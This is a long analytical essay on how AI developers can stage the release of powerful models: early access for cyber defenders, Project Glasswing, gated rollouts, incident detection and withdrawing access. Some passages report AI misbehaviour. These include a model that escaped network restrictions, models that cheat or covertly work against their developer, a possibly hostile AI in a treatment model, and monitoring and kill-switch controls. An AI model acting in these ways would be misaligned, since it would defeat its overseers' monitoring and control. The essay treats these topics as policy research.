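Landolt and colleagues solve the game by backward induction. They start with the last round and work out the best move for each side in every position the race could have reached. They use the resulting value of each position to work out the best moves in the round before, and so on back to the start. The result is the expected damage when both sides play as well as possible. The defender's welfare is the negative of that damage, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The lab repeats the calculation for every window, subtracts 0.05 units for each week it keeps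 the model from the public, and picks the window with the highest total.

Their estimates for two of Anthropic's models show why the window helps. They estimate that the weekly chance of finding a flaw rises from 0.22 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.31 with Claude Mythos Preview, and the chance of writing an exploit rises from 0.14 to 0.26. The chance of writing a patch rises only from 0.24 to 0.31, and the chance of testing it from 0.29 to 0.37. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, and shipping a finished patch takes one week. For a single flaw, this gives the following averages.

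| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

In the table, the defender finishes first only if it gets the model before the attacker does. Giving the model to everybody at once speeds up the defender by three weeks but the attacker by more than four and a half. The table leaves out exploits built from patches and assumes that the early-access window lasts longer than the race between defender and attacker.

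In the main version of the game, with two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it lowers the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, from −13.22. If the attacker never got anything better than Opus 4.6, welfare would rise by about 3.75 units, so the 24-week window provides most of the benefit of a permanent advantage.

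### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The length of the window depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on what a week's delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of costs and reported the window for one value in that range. The best window drops from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two. They never model more than three flaws, whereas Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. They say the game identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration, so it doesn't justify withholding a model for exactly 24 weeks.

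The finding that some head start is better than none looks more robust. In the version of the game with one flaw, Landolt and colleagues redrew the capability estimates 150 times within their margins of error, and early access for defenders was the best policy in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview. But the draws varied only those estimates, so they don't test whether the structure of the game is right.

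Landolt and colleagues got their capability estimates by having the language model GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each one test results and asked for the weekly chances of success. The margins of error come from disagreement between the roles, so they would not account for a mistake that GPT-5.1 makes in every role.

Mozilla's experience suggests that the panel may have underestimated how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that its work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes and its work with Mythos Preview led to 271. That is a twelvefold increase, while the panel's estimate of the chance of finding a flaw rises by only about 40%. Bug counts and weekly probabilities aren't directly comparable, and Mozilla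 may have put more effort into the later search. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer should check the panel's figures against real searches before relying on them.

Landolt and colleagues also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Real defenders usually learn about an exploit when somebody uses it. The researchers acknowledge that this overstates the defender's strength, but argue that it does not affect the release decision, because the protection comes from the difference in capability. Their argument plausibly supports the direction of the result but does not establish its size, since a defender who repaired the wrong flaws first would waste part of the head start.

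In the game, the attacker stays on the older model until the developer ends the window, but a rival lab could release an equally capable model to everyone much sooner. If it did so in week 10 of a 24-week window, the remaining 14 weeks would keep the developer's model from ordinary users but do little to slow attackers. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. A possible rival release is a reason to plan for a shorter window. It is also a reason to give defenders the model immediately, because under an embargo they would lose the ten weeks of access before the rival's release.

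### What Project Glasswing did

Anthropic tried something close to this policy with Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme on 7 April, named eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

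The lab in Landolt and colleagues' game chooses a date for public release, whereas Anthropic made release conditional on having safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model.

In a May update under the same title, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI found 271 of them, including 180 of high severity. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's Firefox team concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

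These figures count flaws found and fixed. They don't measure attacks prevented, because nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have discovered. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that every bug it had seen could have been found by an elite human researcher. Well-funded attackers may therefore have already known about some of the flaws, which would make fixing them especially valuable. Restricting Mythos Preview also doesn't stop these attackers from finding other flaws without it.

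The main difficulty was fixing the flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to the maintainers and knew of patches for only 75. Some delay was normal, because the industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may also have missed unannounced patches. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

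This supports a less noticed finding by Landolt and colleagues. When they varied each capability in turn, the defender's speed at writing and testing patches had the most influence on both attack success and welfare. A developer should therefore ask whether a potential partner can fix the flaws it finds and get the fixes to users. Anthropic reported that companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. If the partner is a volunteer project, money for maintainers may help more than access. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million in credits.

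Bug reports that turn out to be wrong also use up maintainers' time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop", easy to produce and slow to deal with. Mythos Preview did much better. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source code that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

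*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the programme, including more from power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion, and governments played a larger part in such choices later in the year.

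The programme's two hundred organisations were at most about 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's share of the benefit was probably much larger, because a repair to a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. In the terms of the running example, Anthropic was trying to make b much larger than e. It published good evidence that b was large, but the evidence on e is weaker because few outsiders could see how partners used the model or how well they protected it.

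### Limiting what the system may do

A developer can also release the system to more people but let it do less. One advantage is that the developer does not have to guess who is trustworthy. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses a related problem in which the doubt is about the AI itself. A designer wants an AI to choose which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The AI may share the designer's goal or have exactly the opposite one, and the designer cannot tell which.

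The designer can limit how many patients the AI may treat and what information it receives about them. For each combination of limits, Fudenberg and Liang calculate the best-case result, where the AI is helpful and the information turns out to be useful, and the worst-case result, where a hostile AI uses the information to do damage. The best available pairs of results form what they call the risk-reward frontier, where the designer cannot improve the best case without making the worst case worse.

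In their example, the treatment would help 4 in 9 patients. The last column of the table applies Hurwicz's rule with a pessimism of 5/8, the value Fudenberg and Liang use.

| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 4 in 9, full information | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Treat 1 in 6, full information | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
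| Treat 1 in 6, restricted information | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

Reducing the number of patients makes the AI less influential, but it shrinks the best case and the worst case by the same amount, so the ratio of possible gain to possible loss stays the same. Restricting the AI's information improves that ratio. In the last row, the AI can pick out patients who are sure to benefit, but it cannot pick out any group in which the treatment works for fewer than one in three. Even a hostile AI then has to help at least a third of the people it treats. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, so the designer would use the AI with any pessimism below 3/4, compared with 1/2 when the AI has full information.

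The cap on numbers is still useful because, without it, a hostile AI with full information could treat everyone the treatment harms, lowering the worst case from −0.44 to −0.56. Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious designer should rely on the AI first where existing knowledge leaves the decision closest to a toss-up. If the treatment works for 44% of young patients, 70% of the middle-aged and 10% of the old, the designer should stop using the AI for the old first and for the young last. When the odds already strongly favor one choice, the AI can add less and the designer can do less to guard against a hostile one.

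Misuse has a similar structure, although Fudenberg and Liang do not model it. A developer may not know whether a customer is a defender or an attacker. Limiting how often each customer can use the system constrains both, much like the cap on patients. Blocking a function that attackers need more than defenders would resemble the restriction on information.

The estimates of Landolt and colleagues give a rough idea of what filtering out exploit help could achieve. If everyone could use Mythos Preview to find flaws and write patches, but a filter stopped it from helping with exploits, attackers would have to rely on Opus 4.6 for that step. An attacker would then need 10.4 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, compared with 7.1 weeks if everyone had the full model. The defender would still ship a patch after 10.2 weeks, so the filter would remove the attacker's three-week lead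 without excluding anyone.

This calculation assumes a perfect filter, which nobody has. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, since a security team may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. A filter that blocks all exploits hinders that work, but one that allows them for anyone who claims to be a defender is easy to fool. A determined user may also get the missing step from another model, just as some users of DialoGPT found a substitute for its missing code.

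Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can guarantee how much a piece of information reveals, which is difficult when an AI can infer one fact from several others. They also consider only a single decision and an AI that is either fully helpful or fully hostile. In practice, a developer should look for restrictions that hinder misuse more than legitimate use before shrinking the whole release.

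The developer can combine the approaches by giving the public a restricted version and screened users a fuller one. Anthropic took a similar approach on 6 October 2026, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers of access. Qualified security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work and use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer requests blocked. Members of Project Glasswing move to a tier called Specialized Access.

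### Leaks

A restricted release protects people only while the restriction holds, and adding partners makes a leak more likely. Suppose each partner has a 0.01% chance a week of letting an outsider use the model, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Over 24 weeks, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 50 partners and 38% with 200. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should raise its security requirements as it adds partners. To keep the overall chance at 11% with 200 partners, it would have to reduce each partner's weekly chance of a leak to 0.0025%.

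Such a leak would be more serious if it exposed the model's weights than if it exposed a partner's account. Glasswing partners reach the model through servers run by Anthropic or cloud companies, so Anthropic can cut off a stolen account once somebody notices the theft, but it could not revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

The partners' findings may be as dangerous as the model. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 455 serious open-source flaws that, as far as it knew, were still unpatched, and had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Anyone who stole a list of these flaws would not need Mythos Preview to find them. Developers should therefore protect the findings as carefully as the model, and avoid searching for flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them.

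Attackers can also learn about flaws by studying patches. In the game with two flaws, up to 54% of exploits come from patches when users are slow to install updates, and the share falls to zero when users install them fast enough. This is a good reason to prefer partners with automatic updates.

### Fairness and the concentration of advantage

Choosing partners by how many people they protect favours large organisations. Anthropic's first list included some of the world's richest companies, while a small hospital or a software firm in a poor country had little chance of being on it. Most of these outsiders still benefit when partners fix widely used browsers and operating systems, but the partners don't repair software that the outsiders wrote themselves. When attackers get a comparable model, the outsiders will have had no head start on fixing that software, and attackers who find large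 companies harder to break into may target them instead.

Landolt and colleagues cannot say how much this matters, because their game has a single defender. A developer can reduce the problem by reserving places for the maintainers of software that small organisations depend on, and by paying security firms to scan on behalf of those who could not use the model themselves. The expansion in June went some way towards this with its nonprofits and water and healthcare providers. It would be unfair to demand that the first stage be representative of all potential users, since a random sample would give up most of the protection. (A selected group does have the drawback that its results may not hold for the public.)

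The commercial advantage that partners gain is harder to defend. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a competitor without Mythos Preview might lose customers to them. Mythos Preview is also a general-purpose model with strong coding skills, so partners could benefit from using it for ordinary product development. The argument that everyone gains from safer software justifies access only for security work. A developer that relies on this argument should limit partners to security work by contract, check their usage, and publish the criteria for joining so that a rejected company can challenge the decision.

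Developers also have an interest in how long the restriction lasts. Landolt and colleagues warn that a lab weighing its own losses from delay may choose a shorter window than society would want. But a lab that earns enough from exclusive access may be slow to end it. Anthropic, for example, planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes once the credits ran out. Outsiders can guard against both problems by asking the lab to set a review date at the start and to give reasons if it wants to release earlier or later.

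If more organisations qualify than the developer can safely admit, the developer should consider choosing among them by lottery. Applicants who meet the same security standard and protect similar numbers of people have an equal claim to admission, and a lottery treats them equally without lowering the standard. It also makes it harder for the developer to favour investors, customers and friends. A lottery would be a poor way to choose between a browser maker and a company whose software has a hundred users, because the browser maker protects far more people.

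## Setting the conditions for widening, holding or withdrawing access

After choosing a first stage, the developer should decide what would justify admitting more people before any results come in. Otherwise it may rationalize whichever answer it already prefers. The case for starting small depends largely on being able to change course later, so it helps to know how valuable that ability is.

### What waiting is worth

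Environmental economists worked out the value of waiting in two papers. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development that destroys a natural area, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Waiting has value because planners can still build later but can't restore what they destroy. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

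Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as a difference. B(0, θ) is the later result of leaving the land alone, and B(1, θ) is the later result of developing it. θ is whatever is still unknown, and E is the average over θ.

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The planner chooses after learning θ in the first term and without knowing it in the second. The difference is never negative, because knowing more before choosing can't lower the average result. Fisher shows that financial economists use an equivalent formula to value the right to postpone an investment.

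Suppose the developer in the running example is considering publishing its system's weights, with the same gains and losses as full release. Waiting a quarter would reveal whether L or H is true, without causing any loss. If the developer puts a weight of 30% on H, waiting and then publishing only if L is true gains it 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units on average. If waiting revealed nothing, the developer would withhold the weights in the second quarter too and gain 0. The option value of waiting is therefore 5.6 units. Publishing immediately would lose an average of 3.4 units in each of the two quarters.

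With a weight of 10% on H, the option value is still positive, at 7.2 − 4.2 = 3 units. But publishing immediately gains 8.4 units over the two quarters and waiting gains only 7.2, so the overall advantage of waiting is −1.2 units and the developer should publish. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish the option value from this overall advantage, which can be negative, in reply to a critic who had confused the two. Arrow and Fisher had themselves accepted that some irreversible actions are worth taking.

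Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies option value to regulation, recommending that regulators buy an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely the harm is. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less benefit now in exchange for more later. The OECD points out that option value also requires an opportunity to learn. A developer that withholds a system for a year and learns nothing gives up that year's benefits without becoming better able to decide whether to release it.

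How much the developer can learn by waiting depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" if it can happen without the development, as when biologists study the medicinal uses of wild plants. They call it "dependent" if only the development produces the information, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some development early. The dispute between L and H is about how skilled real attackers are, which the developer may be unable to learn without real users.

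### A gate for the running example

Suppose the developer releases the system to 10% of users for one quarter and then either releases it in full or withdraws it for the second quarter. Harm is again proportional to access, so L predicts 0.2 incidents in the first quarter and H predicts 4. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With m incidents expected, the chance of exactly n is

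P(n) = mⁿ × e^(−m) / n!

The developer sets its gate to widen access after 0 or 1 incidents and withdraw it after 2 or more. Assume for now that it detects every incident. The chance of passing is

under L: e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 0.982

under H: e^(−4) × (1 + 4) = 0.0916

Over two quarters, the plan is then worth 0.8 + 0.982 × 8 = +8.7 units if L is true and −3 − 0.0916 × 30 = −5.7 units if H is true. The table compares the plan with the alternatives, and the averages give H a weight of 30%.

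| Plan for two quarters | If L is true | If H is true | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Release in full, with no way to withdraw | +16 | −60 | −6.8 | 60 |
| Release in full, withdraw after a quarter if H is true | +16 | −30 | +2.2 | 30 |
| Release a fixed 21% | +3.4 | −12.6 | −1.4 | 12.6 |
| Release 10%, then apply the gate | +8.7 | −5.7 | +4.3 | 7.3 |

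The gated plan has both the best average and the smallest regret. The third row is a fairer comparison than the second because a developer that kept the system on its own servers could also end a full release early. But if H is true, the developer would lose 30 units in learning what a 10% release usually reveals with a loss of 3.

Bayes' rule explains why the gate tolerates one incident. An incident is 20 times as likely under H as under L, so each one multiplies the odds of H by 20. The passing of the quarter counts the other way:

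new odds of H = old odds × 20ⁿ × e^(−3.8)

If the weight on H starts at 30%, it falls to 1% after no incidents, falls to 16% after one and rises to 79% after two. Full release breaks even at a weight of 21%, so the developer should widen access after at most one incident and withdraw it after two. The next table shows the results for other thresholds.

| Widen access after | Chance of passing if L is true | Chance of passing if H is true | Average | Largest regret |
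|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 incidents | 82% | 2% | +4.1 | 8.7 |
| 0 or 1 | 98% | 9% | +4.3 | 7.3 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | Over 99% | 24% | +3.1 | 10.1 |

A developer using a conventional statistical standard would have picked the first row. Medical researchers usually limit the chance of wrongly accepting a new treatment to 5%, and the chance of missing a real benefit to between 10% and 20%. In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) instead propose making the trial large enough to keep the largest regret below a chosen amount. Their approach suits a release decision better because it accounts for the size of each mistake as well as its probability. A developer that adopts it should also count the harm done during the first stage, which is included in the tables here.

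With a suitable threshold, a first stage of 15% to 20% would be worth about 4.7 units on average, slightly more than a first stage of 10%.

The gate also needs checking against harm models between L and H, because the plan's result is no longer linear in the number of incidents. After a quarter with no incidents, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 30 incidents a quarter at full release, three times the break-even number. The plan's largest loss, 6.0 units, occurs at about that level. It is only slightly larger than the loss under H, and the largest regret is still 7.3.

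A developer using maxmin still withholds the system, because the gated plan could lose 5.7 units. Without users it gathers no new evidence, so it faces the same choice a quarter later. Even if it ran the first stage and saw no incidents, it would withdraw the system if its rule was to drop only models under which the data had less than a 1% chance. A quarter without incidents has a 1.8% chance under H, so H would stay in the set.

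### Two economic models that disagree about delay

Two economic analyses of how fast society should adopt AI differ on the same issue. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a planner who decides which sectors should switch to a new technology. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so each year without one multiplies the planner's odds of an eventual disaster by e^(−λ), making the planner more optimistic.

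In one illustration, a planner starts with a 20% probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology can't then switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. All sectors have adopted it after about 40 years if its output grows by 2.6% a year, but only after almost 60 years if its output grows by 3.8%.

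Acemoglu and Lensman find that when potential damages are large, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. They assume that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, so faster growth comes with larger potential losses. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a few years' delay matters less. When damages are small, faster growth favours faster adoption. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so the 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations.

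Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that harm shows up only through use. He divides time into two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals first-period adoption as a share of full adoption. The table compares his results with a world where learning is impossible. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt the technology on current evidence.

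| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more in the first period | Adopt less if optimistic, possibly more if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

In the reversible case, even a mildly pessimistic planner should adopt fully at once to find out. For the running example, Gans's reasoning means comparing two quarters of gains under L with one quarter of losses under H. The result, 16(1 − w) − 30w, is positive if the weight w on H is below about 35%, whereas a one-quarter release breaks even at 21%. (The January 2024 version of his paper gives a more generous limit, but this seems to be a sign error, because his own payoff formula leads to 35%.)

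The two papers make different assumptions about whether learning depends on use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it doesn't, partly for simplicity and partly because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They suggest that future work should study trying a technology in a few sectors in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction four decades earlier, and added that how much use learning requires also matters.

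Whether a small first stage makes sense depends on how frequent the harm is, because a small stage is good at exposing frequent harms and bad at exposing rare ones. The chance of seeing at least one incident is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of incidents. When n is 4, this chance is close to 1, and more users add little information. In the running example, a 10% release fails the gate 91% of the time if H is true. When n is very small, the chance is roughly n, so doubling the number of users doubles it. Gans's model assumes this. A tenth of full adoption has only a tenth of the chance of exposing the harm, so his planner should adopt everything or nothing when adoption is reversible. If full release would cause one catastrophe every ten years, a 10% release for three months would have about a 0.25% chance of revealing the harm.

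The developer can also calculate how reliable a laboratory test must be to justify waiting. Suppose it withholds the system for a quarter, runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and then releases in full unless the test detects H. This beats the gated plan only if the test detects H at least 86% of the time. A test might be that reliable about whether the system can write a working exploit, but this is much less likely for who will try and how skilled they are. Gans adds that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people adapt. For example, a short study might find that AI makes exams harder to set and demotivates students, but miss the new ways of learning that come later.

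### Missed and late incidents

The figures so far are for a developer that detects every incident, but real monitoring will miss some. A hospital may not know that the attacker used an AI system, or may not report the attack. If the developer detects only a quarter of incidents, it expects to observe 0.05 incidents in the first stage under L and 1 under H. One observed incident then raises the weight on H from 30% to 77%, so the developer should widen access only if it observes none.

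| Share of incidents detected | Widen access after observing | Chance of passing if L is true | Chance of passing if H is true | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 or 1 | 98% | 9% | +4.3 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 14% | +3.5 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 0 | 95% | 37% | +1.7 | 14.0 |
| 25% | 0 or 1 | Over 99% | 74% | −1.4 | 25.1 |

With a detection rate of 25%, even the corrected gate has a larger regret than the fixed 21% share, which needs no monitoring. The gate does better by this measure only if the detection rate is above about 28%. As the last row shows, keeping the original threshold when most incidents go undetected would leave the developer worse off on average than withholding the system.

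Failing to detect incidents also makes a developer overconfident. After a quarter with no observed incidents, a developer that believes its monitoring is perfect gives H a weight of 1%. If its monitoring detects only 25% of incidents, the weight should be 14%.

A developer should therefore measure its detection rate before the stage begins. It could ask a trusted team to imitate misuse without causing damage, and count how many attempts the monitoring staff notice without warning. The measured rate will be too high if real attackers hide better than the team, so the team's methods should include the best evasion techniques the developer knows. The developer should test reporting by victims separately, since monitoring that detects suspicious conversations may still miss the attacks that follow.

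eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's safety monitoring during development at 20%. Such spending can be worthwhile. In the running example, raising the detection rate from 25% to 50% adds 1.8 units to the plan's average value and lowers its largest regret by 6.

AI systems may also differ in how easy they are to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI evaluates how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developer, as the blogger thezvi reports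 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These checks mainly concern misbehaviour by the model and don't establish what share of customer misuse OpenAI would notice.

Late discovery has much the same effect as poor detection. If incidents take a quarter to come to light on average, some at once and others much later, only about 37% of first-stage incidents will be known when the stage ends. Under H, the system would then pass the original gate 57% of the time. Closing the stage and waiting another quarter would raise the known share to about 77%, but would forgo a quarter's benefit. Attackers who know the rules may also stay quiet until the developer widens access, so the developer may be wise to share the exact threshold with the regulator but withhold it from the public until the stage is over.

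Incident counts are no use for deciding when to withdraw access if the first incident would be a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to severe risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable". Withdrawing access after such harm occurs would be too late, so the conditions for access have to be based on warning signs. For example, the developer might withdraw access if a user gets past a filter on dangerous biology, whether or not any harm follows. A warning sign is useful only if the developer has some evidence that it usually comes before the harm.

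### Looking at the data early

A developer will see its results as they arrive and may be tempted to act before the quarter ends. It can safely act early on bad news: if the gate requires withdrawal after two incidents, withdrawing access as soon as the second one happens doesn't change the chance of passing. Early withdrawal lowers the average first-stage loss under H from 3 units to 1.4 and raises the plan's average value from 4.3 units to 4.8.

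Widening access early because of good results is dangerous. Suppose the developer checks every week and widens access after any three consecutive weeks without an incident. If H is true, there is a 96% chance of such a run at some point in the 13 weeks, so the developer would almost always conclude that the system was safe.

Statisticians who design medical trials have the same problem. If researchers test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points in a trial, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Group-sequential designs fix the number of tests beforehand and divide the permitted error among them. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed an equally strict standard for every test. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a standard that is very strict early on and close to the usual one at the end.

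The same idea works for the gate. Under H, the first six weeks of the stage have a 16% chance of being clean, which is higher than the 9% chance of passing the original gate, so a check at six weeks shouldn't allow widening. The first ten weeks have about a 5% chance of being clean. The developer could widen access after ten clean weeks, and otherwise apply the original gate at the end of the quarter. The total chance of widening access in error would then be about 10%.

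If the developer wants to be able to act at any moment, it can track how much better L has predicted the data than H has. When H is true, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however often the developer looks. In the running example, the ratio is e^(3.8t)/20ⁿ after t quarters and n incidents. Widening access when it reaches 10 gives a simple timetable:

| Incidents so far | Earliest time to widen access |
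|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 8 weeks |
| 1 | About 18 weeks |
| 2 | About 28 weeks |

Each incident adds about ten weeks to the wait. If L is true, the developer has an 89% chance of widening access at the first opportunity. This version of the gate uses the option to hold well, since one incident extends the stage without ending it. It still needs a limit at which the developer withdraws access, because if H is true, the stage would otherwise keep causing harm.

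A confidence sequence applies similar reasoning to every possible harm rate. It is a range that the developer updates as data arrive, with, say, a 95% chance that every version of the range contains the true rate. The developer can widen access when the whole range lies below the break-even rate of 10 incidents a quarter. Ordinary confidence intervals are narrower, but they are reliable only at a time fixed in advance.

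### Likelihood-weighted regret

The calculations with Bayes' rule started from a weight of 30% on H, but some developers won't have a starting weight they can defend. Halpern and Leung's weighted-regret rule doesn't need one. It gives each model a weight equal to its likelihood divided by that of the best predictor, so the best predictor has a weight of 1.

After a clean first stage, the likelihood of the data under H is 2.2% of the likelihood under L. The developer then finds its next share of access by solving

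8(1 − z) = 0.022 × 30z

which gives a release of about 92%. The table compares this rule with expected utility.

| Incidents in the first stage | Weight on H, starting from 30% | Next release under expected utility | Next release under weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 79% | 0% | 3% |

When the evidence is mixed, the weighted rule leads to a partial release, whereas expected utility switches from full release to none. The weighted rule also gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed discarding models whose relative likelihood falls below a cut-off. Halpern and Leung object that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the example of the maxmin developer that withdrew a harmless system shows how much can depend on where it is set.

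A developer that wants to minimise its largest regret over both quarters should still fix its gate in advance. If it starts with 10% and then follows the weighted rule, its largest regret is 8.7 units, compared with 7.3 for the simple gate, because the weighted rule minimises regret after each result, not over the whole plan. The weighted rule is most useful when something happens that the gate doesn't cover.

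### When the next stage differs from the last

These calculations assume that the first stage resembles the next, which it won't if the first users are vetted partners. Under H, the group described earlier, which delivers 20% of the benefit and 2% of the harm, would cause 0.8 incidents in a quarter on average, so it would have a clean record 45% of the time. That clean record would lower the weight on H only from 30% to 17%.

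At a weight of 17% on H, full release would gain 1.7 units on average in the next quarter, and keeping the system with the partners would gain 1.8. The developer should therefore hold, even though 17% is below the usual break-even weight of 21%. That break-even weight assumed that the alternative to full release was to withhold the system and gain nothing. Since the partners now gain something under either model, full release is the better choice only if the weight on H is below about 16%.

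Careful vetting makes the first stage safer but its record less informative, because partners such as hospitals and browser makers won't use the system the way criminals would. Adding more partners would help a little, but it would be better to add a stage between the partners and the public, with a small random sample of ordinary applicants. Even then, a clean record could be luck. If a few criminal groups would do most of the harm, the sample may happen to include none of them.

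Developers also change their systems between stages, so the data no longer come from the stable source that Halpern and Leung's rule assumes. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that companies increasingly update models without fully retraining them. In response, OpenAI planned automated tests that can keep up with these updates, along with more detailed reviews.

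The developer can allow for a change to the system by estimating the chance that it makes the old record irrelevant. Suppose an update after a clean first stage has a 20% chance of doing so, which would return the weight on H to 30%. The weight is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 7%, and full release is still justified. The decision would change only if that chance exceeded 69%, or 36% after a stage with one incident. A small correction to the system's writing style probably doesn't require a new stage, but giving it the ability to run programs on other computers probably does. Changes to the filters matter too, because both harm models depend on the share of attempts that get past them.

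### Making sure that access can end

A gate protects people only if the developer can withdraw access. Under H, each week of full release causes a loss of about 2.3 units. Given a 9% chance that the system wrongly passes the gate, the expected loss is 2.7 units if the full release ends after one quarter and 11 units if ending it takes a year.

Withdrawing access is difficult partly for technical reasons. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes Control Room, a system OpenAI built to stop research work. It can halt further output from a model within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research project having its own off switch. OpenAI had earlier halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions. The 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's own research. Cutting off outside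 customers involves further problems, such as copies of the model on a cloud partner's servers.

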